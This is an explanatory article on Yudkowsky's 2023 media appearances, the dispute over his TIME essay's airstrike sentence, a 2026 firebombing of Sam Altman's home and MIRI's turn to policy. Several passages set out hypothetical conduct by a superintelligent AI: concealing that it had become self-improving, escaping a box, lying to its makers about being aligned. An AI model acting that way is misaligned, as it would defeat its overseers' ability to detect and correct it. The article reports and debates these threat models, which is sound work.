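# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 media appearances and the dispute over their effects

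## The podcast interviews: what Yudkowsky argued and how his hosts reacted

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth. For most of that time he addressed specialists, donors and the readers of LessWrong, the community blog he started. In early 2023 he took the argument to a mass audience through long podcast interviews, an essay in TIME and a TED talk. People who share his worry have disagreed since about whether this helped. Some credit his bluntness with making it possible to discuss the subject, while others think he put off the people he needed to persuade.

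Yudkowsky holds that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that by default it would then kill everyone. Superintelligence here means an AI that outperforms every human, and humanity as a whole, at all cognitive tasks. Aligning it means making it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tried to solve alignment before anyone built a system that needed it. Its staff did technical research, and its outreach went mostly to specialists. In 2020 MIRI judged that this research had largely failed. Yudkowsky said the same in 2023, explaining that the institute had tried ideas without knowing whether they would work, and most had not. By then he was burned out after twenty years and on sabbatical, which gave him time for podcasts.

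OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 created an audience for Yudkowsky's interviews. Within months, people who had never thought about AI risk were using a program that could hold a conversation. Yudkowsky said he had seen where things were heading in 2015, when a conference on AI risk that Elon Musk attended led to the founding of OpenAI. But he felt he could not say what he thought without baffling people until AI systems became visibly powerful.

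### The Bankless interview

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, planned to start their interview with Yudkowsky with ChatGPT and finish with what AI would mean for crypto. They released the episode on 20 February 2023 under the title "We're All Gonna Die".

Adams first asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero. He said users sometimes found new prompts that got more out of it, but each gain was small, and it would need a very large one to take over the world. He hoped the technology would stall at that level for ten years, but he did not expect it to, because investors were putting in so much money that even one per cent of it, well spent, would produce real progress.

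Yudkowsky used share prices to explain superintelligence to an audience of investors. Someone with no special knowledge cannot improve on the market's estimate of what Microsoft stock will cost next week, since the price already reflects whatever that person knows. Similarly, a human cannot improve on the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its move may not be the best possible, but a human who picks a different one will do worse. He argued that a superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity on every question, so anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be wrong.

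Yudkowsky based his prediction of extinction on the same comparison, in which an observer can predict that the stronger player will win without predicting the moves. He claimed that a superintelligence, whatever its goals, could serve them better by using the matter in people and their farms than by leaving them alone, though he did not claim to know what it would actually do. The inference holds only if those goals leave people out, and he spent much of the interview defending that premise.

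His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced creatures who had no concept of a gene until recently, invented contraception and like ice cream better than any food their ancestors ate. Engineers train an AI by adjusting an enormous array of numbers until its outputs score well, and Yudkowsky saw no guarantee that the resulting AI would want what they had scored it for. He said the difficulty arises well before anyone tries to give an AI morality. He doubted that anyone could direct a powerful AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect.

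He thought the most obvious threshold for the emergence of such a system was an AI able to write the next AI. A machine better than people at everything would also be better at building AI, so each advance would speed up the next. A laboratory could reach that threshold by spending ten times as much on hardware, finding a new algorithm or finally getting last year's to work well. The system would have no reason to reveal what had happened. It could work through people at first, then do without them once it had its own technology.

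Adams asked whether this was the consensus view and, if not, why other smart people in the field were less alarmed. Yudkowsky said that it was not, and that the optimists had yet to run into the real difficulties of alignment. Researchers in a new science, he argued, usually start out hopeful and learn how hard their problems are by failing. The founders of AI thought in the mid-1950s that ten people could make substantial progress on language and self-improvement in a summer, but the work took about seventy years. He thought researchers would solve alignment too if they had fifty years and unlimited attempts, but that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. He also did not expect a smaller disaster to serve as a warning. He predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people.

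Yudkowsky thought international agreement would be hard for a related reason. He asked the hosts to imagine that a high enough pile of laundry detergent produced gold, but that past some size the pile would set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could calculate that size, and the people collecting the gold did not want to hear about the danger. He would give only a loose range for timing, saying it could take three years or fifteen, and he did not expect it to take fifty unless some civilisational catastrophe happened in between.

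The hosts never got to the subject of crypto. Adams said on air that the remaining questions now felt pointless, and Hoffman said that he had had nothing to add for a while. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams told listeners to skip the episode if they were not ready for an existential crisis. He compared himself to a patient whose doctor has been honest about a terminal illness. He also said that he wanted to refute Yudkowsky but did not know enough to try. Hoffman took it more calmly, and one listener attributed the difference to Adams having children. In the follow-up session, Adams said that both Yudkowsky's argument and his sincerity had shaken him. His reaction is one of the clearest recorded cases of the interviews affecting someone, though he had no means of checking what he heard.

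Near the end, Yudkowsky told the hosts, "When everything is in ruins, you might as well speak the truth." He called the interview an experiment and thought it would most likely do more harm than good, because it would draw in people with clever ideas that he had rejected twenty years earlier. He could imagine it helping if one listener with the right sort of pessimism thought of something he had missed. When Adams asked about educating the public, Yudkowsky gave himself and MIRI some credit for the existing awareness but doubted that more would help. Even if one person in ten understood, he asked, what would they do? He thought any hope lay in a technical solution, and that anyone counting on politics had not understood the technical problem.

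Listeners questioned Yudkowsky in the follow-up session. One asked why a superintelligence would not just ignore humanity. He agreed that it would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly, but argued that instilling a little care is as hard as instilling a lot. When asked whether an AI could solve alignment, he replied that a machine motivated to answer honestly would already be aligned, and that its makers would struggle to tell whether it was lying. He compared the remaining hope to that of a patient with stage-four cancer whose body might yet rally, and said he was still acting on it because he saw nothing better to do. Asked to picture a good outcome a century later, he said that somebody would have solved alignment and the superintelligences would be treating people very well.

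### The replies of Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky had complained on the show that eminent scientists mocked his view without engaging with the arguments. Quintin Pope (2023) went through the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope described himself as an alignment insider and estimated the chance of doom at around 5 per cent.

Pope's central objection is that evolution and AI training work differently. Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but each person acquires the contents of their brain during their lifetime. AI training adjusts those contents directly. Early humans who hunted gazelles and modern humans who buy ice cream are therefore two sets of learners, raised in different surroundings and rewarded for different things. Yudkowsky had treated them as one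 trained system that went wrong when its surroundings changed. On Pope's reading, the ice cream story shows only that a learner repeats what it is rewarded for, and the remedy is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour.

If this is right, Yudkowsky loses his only precedent from nature for training going wrong, though training could still go wrong. Pope conceded that it is not easy to avoid giving the wrong rewards, especially since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know.

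Yudkowsky and Pope also disagreed about how strange an artificial mind is likely to be. Yudkowsky had pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that the minds engineers can build in the near future occupy a very small part of that space, because few learning methods work well and most of the training data is human writing. As evidence that trained systems have little room to differ, he pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by varying only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. Hoffman had raised a similar point in the follow-up session, when he asked Yudkowsky whether data produced by humans must carry human values. Yudkowsky granted that an AI trained on it would probably understand a good deal about people, but said nobody knew how to make that understanding guide the AI's own plans. The central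 question is whether a machine that models human values well will also tend to act on them, and the resemblance in training data does not settle it.

In a short direct response, Yudkowsky remarked that the piece was long and asked for its strongest point. He also found it odd that anyone would choose to answer an unscripted talk for beginners, and suggested answering an item from his written list of reasons for pessimism instead. Pope had done that seven months earlier, with the item on evolution. The reply to the podcast drew more than twenty times as many comments in a day as that earlier post had drawn, so the popular interview brought Yudkowsky's ideas more scrutiny than the specialist text had.

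The exchange did clear up one misunderstanding. On the podcast, Yudkowsky had described how fast programs overtook the best human Go players, and added that those programs did not even get smarter as they ran. Pope took him to be denying that AI improves during training. Yudkowsky replied that he meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, learns nothing lasting from each use. Pope amended his text but still disagreed. He wrote that developers could already let a model learn while running, but mostly chose not to because of the expense and the risk that users would feed it bad data. The systems that did learn this way had shown no great leap, so he did not expect one if more developers adopted the method.

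Adams and Hoffman meanwhile sought a second opinion from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had been debating Yudkowsky on the subject for more than a decade. They released Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023) on 17 April. Hanson had not heard the first interview, so he answered the scenario as he knew it from the older debate, by counting its assumptions.

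Hanson told Bankless that a fast takeoff that ends the world would require several steps, each unlikely and all of them together very unlikely. One AI among many would have to discover a way of improving itself. The discovery would have to be a single large leap, useful for almost every task, and keep producing gains over many orders of magnitude. The owners, who test and monitor the system, would have to fail to notice. The system would also have to change from a tool into an agent with plans of its own, and its goals would have to change beyond recognition. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he told Richard Hanania that the chance of this kind of takeoff ending the world was less than one per cent.

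The hosts offered what they took to be Yudkowsky's answer, that this is simply what intelligence does, as humans prove. Hanson agreed that the human example was a reason to expect enormous change in the long run, but denied that it made a particular event in a particular computer within a few years any more likely.

Part of this misses what Yudkowsky had said to the same hosts. He had claimed that an AI's makers would not know how to give it good goals in the first place, so his argument did not depend on good goals later going bad. It also did not require one system to pull ahead entirely by its own discovery, since a bigger budget or a better algorithm would be enough. Hanson's stronger objection was to Yudkowsky's scenario of one dominant AI with no rivals and no internal conflicts. In a world of many AIs, Hanson said, each would need law and property rights to keep the peace with the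 others, and the same rules could protect humans. He compared humans to pensioners, whom younger people could physically kill and rob, but only by wrecking the institutions that protect everyone else. On the first show Yudkowsky had dismissed the hope that good AIs would defeat bad ones, arguing that nobody can make a good one. That leaves open whether AIs with no affection for people might still find it useful to respect people's property.

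Hanson's reassurance had limits too. He expected our descendants, artificial or not, to grow away from our values, just as we have abandoned many of our ancestors', and he allowed that the change might take a century instead of a million years. He thought people could do little to control AI before they had real systems to study. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes him comparing this to someone in 1500 trying to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations.

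Yudkowsky's interview on Bankless left Adams badly frightened, which led the hosts to seek out a critic. Two months after that interview, Hanson told them that he would oppose a pause in AI development even if governments could enforce it worldwide. He thought six months would teach researchers very little, and he expected fear to stretch the pause into decades, as he believed had happened with nuclear power. Neither host ended up calling for AI development to stop. Hoffman, summing up, described himself and Adams as technology optimists who shared Hanson's wish to keep exploring.

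### Fridman, Patel, TED and Bartlett

By then Yudkowsky had given long interviews on two larger podcasts. His interview with Lex Fridman came out on 30 March, the day after his TIME essay. According to the outline for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, it ran for more than three hours and covered GPT-4, whether to publish its code, consciousness, ego, mortality and love. The longest segment, at 52 minutes, was on how AI might kill people.

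Yudkowsky wanted Fridman to reason his way to the danger, so he asked him to imagine being shut in a box, thinking much faster than everyone outside, and to work out what he could do from there. Fridman kept drifting away, and Yudkowsky kept bringing him back. A listener on LessWrong called the passage painful and thought that giving Fridman several answers to choose from would have let it end. Another said that a speaker who is frustrated with people for not getting the point is probably boring them, since they can't see why they should try. The audience had to wait for Fridman to solve the puzzle, whereas on Bankless Yudkowsky had done the reasoning himself, using comparisons that investors already understood.

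Dwarkesh Patel came to his interview, which followed on 6 April, with objections prepared. By his own description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he spent four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone while Yudkowsky explained why each was wrong. Patel engaged with the argument at greater length than the Bankless hosts had and still thought doom unlikely. He directed impatient listeners to a stretch of more than an hour on his main reasons.

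In February Yudkowsky had told Bankless that people who hoped for a political solution had not understood the problem, but five weeks later, in TIME, he called for a worldwide moratorium. When Patel asked about the essay, Yudkowsky said he had no elaborate purpose in writing it. He said he had assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the idea had no popular support, but he thought it undignified not even to say what ought to be done. Nobody in government had given him reason to believe they understood the problem. He was encouraged, though, by reports that ordinary people were more willing than his usual contacts to consider that building such systems was a bad idea and that companies should just not do it. This surprised Patel, who had expected the eccentrics of Silicon Valley to be more receptive.

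Yudkowsky had only minutes for his TED talk, also in April, compared with hours on the podcasts. He had time to state his conclusion but very little to address the objections that Patel had raised. MIRI considered another long interview, with the venture capitalist and podcast host Logan Bartlett, the best on substance.

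## The TIME essay, the White House question and the sentence about airstrikes

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He was responding to the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had just released. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signers at the time, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

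Yudkowsky recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that TIME gave him one day to write the essay because it would otherwise have stopped being topical. The short deadline fits his remark to Patel that he had no elaborate purpose in writing it. He also recalled thinking that he had quite carefully worded the passage on airstrikes, which people have argued about ever since.

### A moratorium instead of a pause

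Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. He respected those who had and thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but he believed they had understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter concerned AI with "human-competitive" intelligence, while he was worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people. He thought a lab might cross a critical line without noticing.

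He used rough arithmetic to argue that six months was too short. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to GPT-4. Making a superintelligence safe, even if that only meant it would not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. They would also have to succeed on the first serious attempt, as he had argued on Bankless. He did not think the labs' plans would shorten the work. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he thought DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all.

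Yudkowsky also explained that he was writing for the public because he wanted people outside the industry to step in. Many researchers expected a catastrophe, he claimed, but kept going because each believed the others would carry on if they quit. He was encouraged by reports of ordinary people's good sense, which he later mentioned to Patel. He quoted an email from his partner about her daughter losing a first tooth, and wrote of the grief of thinking that the girl would not get to grow up.

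The policy he proposed begins with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said he might exempt systems that worked only on biology and never learned from internet text, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

The moratorium would work by controlling computing power. Labs train their largest models on huge clusters of specialised chips called GPUs, and Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut those clusters down and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and would have to lower the cap over the years because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less hardware. He did not give a figure for the cap or name a body to set it.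 MIRI has since drafted a treaty under which countries would gather the chips in a limited number of data centres and use them only under international supervision.

Training could still move to a country that stayed out of the moratorium, so Yudkowsky called for enforcement. If intelligence showed that such a country was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a violation of the moratorium more than a war between nations, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

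### The White House briefing

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject with the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, the next afternoon. The official White House transcript identifies him only as "Peter". He started with the pause letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had issued the previous October. She said that a comprehensive process was under way to give the federal government a cohesive approach.

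Doocy then cited Yudkowsky without naming him. He said an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that a comprehensive process was in place and that officials had seen the letter and understood its signers' concerns.

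His last question was whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and mentioned the comprehensive process for the fifth time. After more laughter, she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter returned to the subject of an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, calling it "a little more serious topic".

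Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's words correctly but changed the condition attached to them. Yudkowsky had written that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current circumstances, was that everyone would die. In Doocy's version, everyone dies if there is no indefinite pause. The two claims are similar only if one expects the labs to succeed soon, as Yudkowsky did, and Doocy left out both that assumption and the words "most likely". His question about self-awareness also departed from the essay, in which Yudkowsky had said that none of the danger depends on whether AIs are conscious.

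MIRI has described the exchange as "concerned questioning", which is generous. Doocy asked three times, and "But is it?" invited a serious answer. But the transcript records laughter four times, Jean-Pierre never addressed the claim that AI might kill everyone, and nobody at the briefing mentioned airstrikes. One reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, thought the clip could have come from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts shrug off an approaching comet. Another reader thought things were going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier.

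### A call for violence, or for a treaty?

Elsewhere, the airstrike sentence quickly became the best-known part of the essay. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* presented Yudkowsky as asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the likelihood that his policy would start a nuclear war. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened with the claim that "we may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity". On the EA Forum, a critic objected that a very prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The critic saw this as a reason to take seriously the warnings against naive utilitarianism, in which people do extreme things because their estimates of the consequences seem to justify them.

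Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and others accused him of calling for war on countries that had never agreed to his rules. He has a much better answer to the first accusation than to the second.

He answered the first in an addendum on 30 March. He wrote that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and police may shoot those who try to escape. A treaty that works, he argued, may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit this openly, so that opponents could argue that the policy did not justify the force. He thought it unfair to punish him for that honesty by calling a proposal for law and treaty a call for violence. He gave the example of local planning rules that block new housing. He thinks these rules are wrong and knows they are backed by force, but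 he does not endorse shooting the councillor who enforces them. He warned that blurring this distinction might encourage actual terrorism.

One LessWrong commenter, who sympathised with Yudkowsky's bluntness, was not satisfied by the distinction and replied that someone killed by a lawful strike is no less dead. People find state violence easier to accept, the commenter argued, only because governments have taught them to use a different word for it. But the commenter agreed that anyone who wants a treaty to work must support enforcing it by force if diplomacy fails. Whatever one calls an airstrike, Yudkowsky was addressing governments, not inviting readers to attack anything themselves.

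In a second addendum, on 31 March, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The essay's text supports his account. Vice's headline also has some basis, because he did rank extinction by AI as worse than a full nuclear exchange. However, accepting a risk of nuclear war is different from preferring one.

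He conceded part of the second complaint. Most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and he agreed that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to say it was ready to strike a country outside it. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He argued that without the attack, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

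Osirak shows that a state can carry out such a strike without starting a larger war, but it is a weak precedent for enforcing a treaty. Iraq had signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and Israel had not, so Israel was acting for its own security, not to enforce an agreement. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Council's approval. The allied states in Yudkowsky's proposal would need that approval or have to persuade others that a computer cluster abroad amounts to an attack on them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the threat to apply even to nuclear-armed countries.

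He made the threat so plainly because, he argued, wars often begin when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that large GPU clusters could wipe out their populations, a Russian threat to retaliate would not make them back down, and Russia needed to know this in advance. He held that they would act this way even if the clusters were in fact harmless. That is a good argument for announcing a threat one intends to carry out, but it does not show that the threat is wise, because allies who were wrong about AI would be risking nuclear war over harmless clusters.

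Yudkowsky called the policy a last resort and did not expect any government to adopt it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The dispute revived in April 2026. At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. Villalobos (2026), an FBI agent, states in *Criminal Complaint* that Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. He was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document in three parts.

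In the first part, "Your Last Warning", the writer says he killed or tried to kill Altman and lists names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He writes that if he is going to advocate that others kill, he must lead by example. The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos quotes only a few lines, and neither Yudkowsky nor the TIME essay appears in the complaint.

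Other evidence points to a fear of extinction. Longview Investigations, whose journalists had interviewed Moreno-Gama in January, described him as a community college student with a part-time job who believed that AI was about to end humanity. They had found him on a Discord chat server named Stop AI after the protest group, where he used the name "Butlerian Jihad", from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In an exchange with the journalists' podcast, he brought up "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", which the Colorado station KRDO explained as a reference to the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported six long posts on his Substack newsletter between January and March, including "A Eulogy for Man".

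His known connection to Yudkowsky is a Substack account in his name that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares. So he had very probably come across Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction. This doesn't show that he had read the TIME essay, or that he took a sentence about what governments should do as permission to act himself.

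The accused man's responsibility for his actions is also in dispute. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told Courthouse News that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had apparently acted in an acute mental health crisis (*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, saw no evidence of that and thought he understood what he believed his mission to be.

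Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and two federal charges. The more serious federal charge, attempting to destroy property with explosives, carries five to twenty years in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that, at a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer attributed the attack to acute psychosis, for which he was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment,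 but that the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

### Who was to blame

Within days, people were blaming the attack on those who warn about extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jenkins called on the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" in discussions of AI, though she did not single out one side. *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, a polemic on the partisan website Garry's List, went furthest, calling such attacks the predictable endpoint of an ideology funded and amplified by people who should have known better.

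Garry's List also reported that Moreno-Gama had held six community roles within PauseAI, a protest group named after the pause letter. PauseAI gave a different account in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). It condemned the attack unequivocally and said that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, which Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) dated to December 2025, he wrote that "we are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI argued that violence becomes more likely when worried people have no peaceful outlet and end up acting alone. Someone KRDO interviewed said more generally that it is not unusual for movements of this kind to produce a radical flank, a fringe that goes further than the rest.

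Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* by distinguishing force that people can predict and avoid, such as the penalty for not paying taxes, from violence that may come from anyone at any time. He argued that a ban on superintelligence needs the first kind because an AI built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely as one built there, so the ban has to apply everywhere.

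For the same reason, he argued, attacking an individual could not work even for someone with no morals. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Stopping five per cent of AI research would delay everyone's death a little, rather than save five per cent of humanity. He compared a desperate person who turns to violence to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not help however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

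He also returned to the airstrike sentence, complaining that opponents had put "bombing datacenters" in quotation marks although he never wrote the phrase, and had turned a proposal for states to defend an agreed ban into encouragement for a man with a truck bomb. The phrase describes the means fairly, since an airstrike is a bombing, but it leaves out who would order the strike and under what agreement. He gave the hypothetical example of North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. In that case, he said, the allies should first explain how frightened they were, and use a conventional missile only if diplomacy failed.

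Responding to the charge of incitement, Yudkowsky agreed that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and said that they were doing so. He disagreed that people should stop discussing a danger to all of humanity because a disturbed person might react violently. He accused some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster, of goading his side into violence because they knew violence would discredit its cause. He said he did not wish Altman any "fire in the night".

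His practical argument depends on attackers reasoning as he does, and readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doubted that they would. One pointed out that nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker could believe that removing him would buy time. Another agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that only states can provide it. This reader neither expected nor hoped that sane people would refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. The comment is uncomfortable for Yudkowsky, who had written that almost everyone who takes the danger seriously understands why violence is useless.

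A longer reply on LessWrong agreed with him about violence but not about law. Its author thought that countries would defect from a treaty because each expects to win decisively by building superintelligence first, while nobody expects to win a nuclear war. Governments can detect uranium enrichment by its heat and vibration, but a state could spread training across thousands of ordinary servers. Cautious companies would then stop while authoritarian governments continued in secret. The author also doubted that anyone would believe the threat of airstrikes, because great powers often retreat from their commitments, and noted that North Korea had signed the non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb anyway. A commenter replied that North Korea's first nuclear test came 21 years after it signed, which suggested that the treaty had achieved something.

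## The case that blunt warnings helped

Yudkowsky's defenders make four claims. They say that ordinary people took his warning more sensibly than specialists had expected, and that he widened the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as absurd. They also say that his extreme demand made smaller ones look reasonable, and that he could not honestly have asked for less because he was almost certain of disaster. The last claim could be true even if he persuaded nobody, but the other three need evidence.

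### How outsiders reacted

Much of the evidence about outsiders comes from Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to arguments about extinction than it expected, and that their responses had been "pretty reasonable". It gave the Bankless interview and the TIME essay as examples, and said the essay was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Many people therefore opened the essay, but the traffic doesn't show how many finished it or agreed. Even weaker evidence comes from the EA Forum, where one reader was encouraged by the news that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

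Another forum reader sent the essay to four friends to find out whether it would alienate newcomers. None of the four worked on AI, belonged to the forum's community or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts who thought it possible, and favoured slowing development drastically. Another found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving is dangerous, and wanted safeguards, but thought the essay overwrought and its argument incomplete. Both favoured measures short of an indefinite worldwide moratorium. The reader thought the friends were open to the essay's ideas, but had chosen them for being smart and reasonable and did not claim that they represented TIME's audience.

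A larger test gave similar results. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* surveyed 350 American adults, recruited online in April 2023, before and after giving each group of 50 one of seven media items about extinction by AI. Yudkowsky's readers raised their average estimate of the risk by 11 percentage points, more than any other group. Readers of another TIME essay, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised theirs by about 4. On other measures, Yudkowsky's essay did no better than conventional coverage. Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose in 48 per cent of his readers, the same share as for the CNN and CNBC items and below the 52 per cent for The Economist's. Concern rose by 1.3 points on a ten-point scale among readers of each TIME essay.

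With groups of 50, chance could have produced some of these differences. People also answered straight after reading, when they could probably guess what the researchers were interested in. But the results count against the idea that the essay made most readers take the danger less seriously. The test did not measure what participants thought of Yudkowsky.

Some people who heard about AI risk that spring went to LessWrong, where the moderators struggled to keep up. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from April 2023, describes an influx of users who wanted to discuss AI but did not know the site's standards of argument. Traffic had doubled in a year. The team decided to hide newcomers' comments until a moderator approved them, and considered limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week. A moderator wrote that, particularly since the TIME essay, people had been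 coming to the site to call the regulars doomsday cultists, which the moderator thought was a fairly reasonable reaction to hearing an extreme claim for the first time. So the essay brought LessWrong attention as well as some hostile visitors, although the team said its users had begun to change years earlier.

### MIRI's change of strategy

The best-documented effect of the reception was on MIRI itself, which in 2023 began to put policy and communications ahead of research. The institute had previously placed more hope in a technical solution because getting countries to agree on a ban, and enforcing it, seemed so obviously difficult. MIRI said it changed its mind because it had lost further hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the "moderate success" of its communications had made it more hopeful about persuading governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some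 of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous systems might need few further advances.

MIRI now wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan. When a LessWrong reviewer later described Yudkowsky's TIME essay as a milestone in MIRI's turn to policy, he replied that he was not a great optimist about policy and that "There is just nothing else left."

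Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the overall choice. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought the institute could contribute more through research in the longer run. She thought government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at the labs still needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments. She considered these more urgent than philosophical arguments for the public, and over the following one to three years she expected more from persuading the labs than from regulation.

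The reception therefore changed how Yudkowsky's own organisation used its staff and money, though it had been looking for a new plan since 2020.

### The Overton window

The most striking sign that the subject had become respectable was a Senate forum in December 2023, eight months after a reporter's question about everyone on Earth dying drew laughter at the White House. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators invited sixteen people, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to discuss "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe.

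Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, thought Yudkowsky's essay and TED talk "appear to have had a big impact". But when MIRI explained the wider shift in opinion, it called the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, "pivotal". It said the same of the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. MIRI had an incentive to credit Yudkowsky, so its emphasis on others carries some weight. Neither MIRI nor Stewart claims that he made it easier for them to speak, though a defender could argue this.

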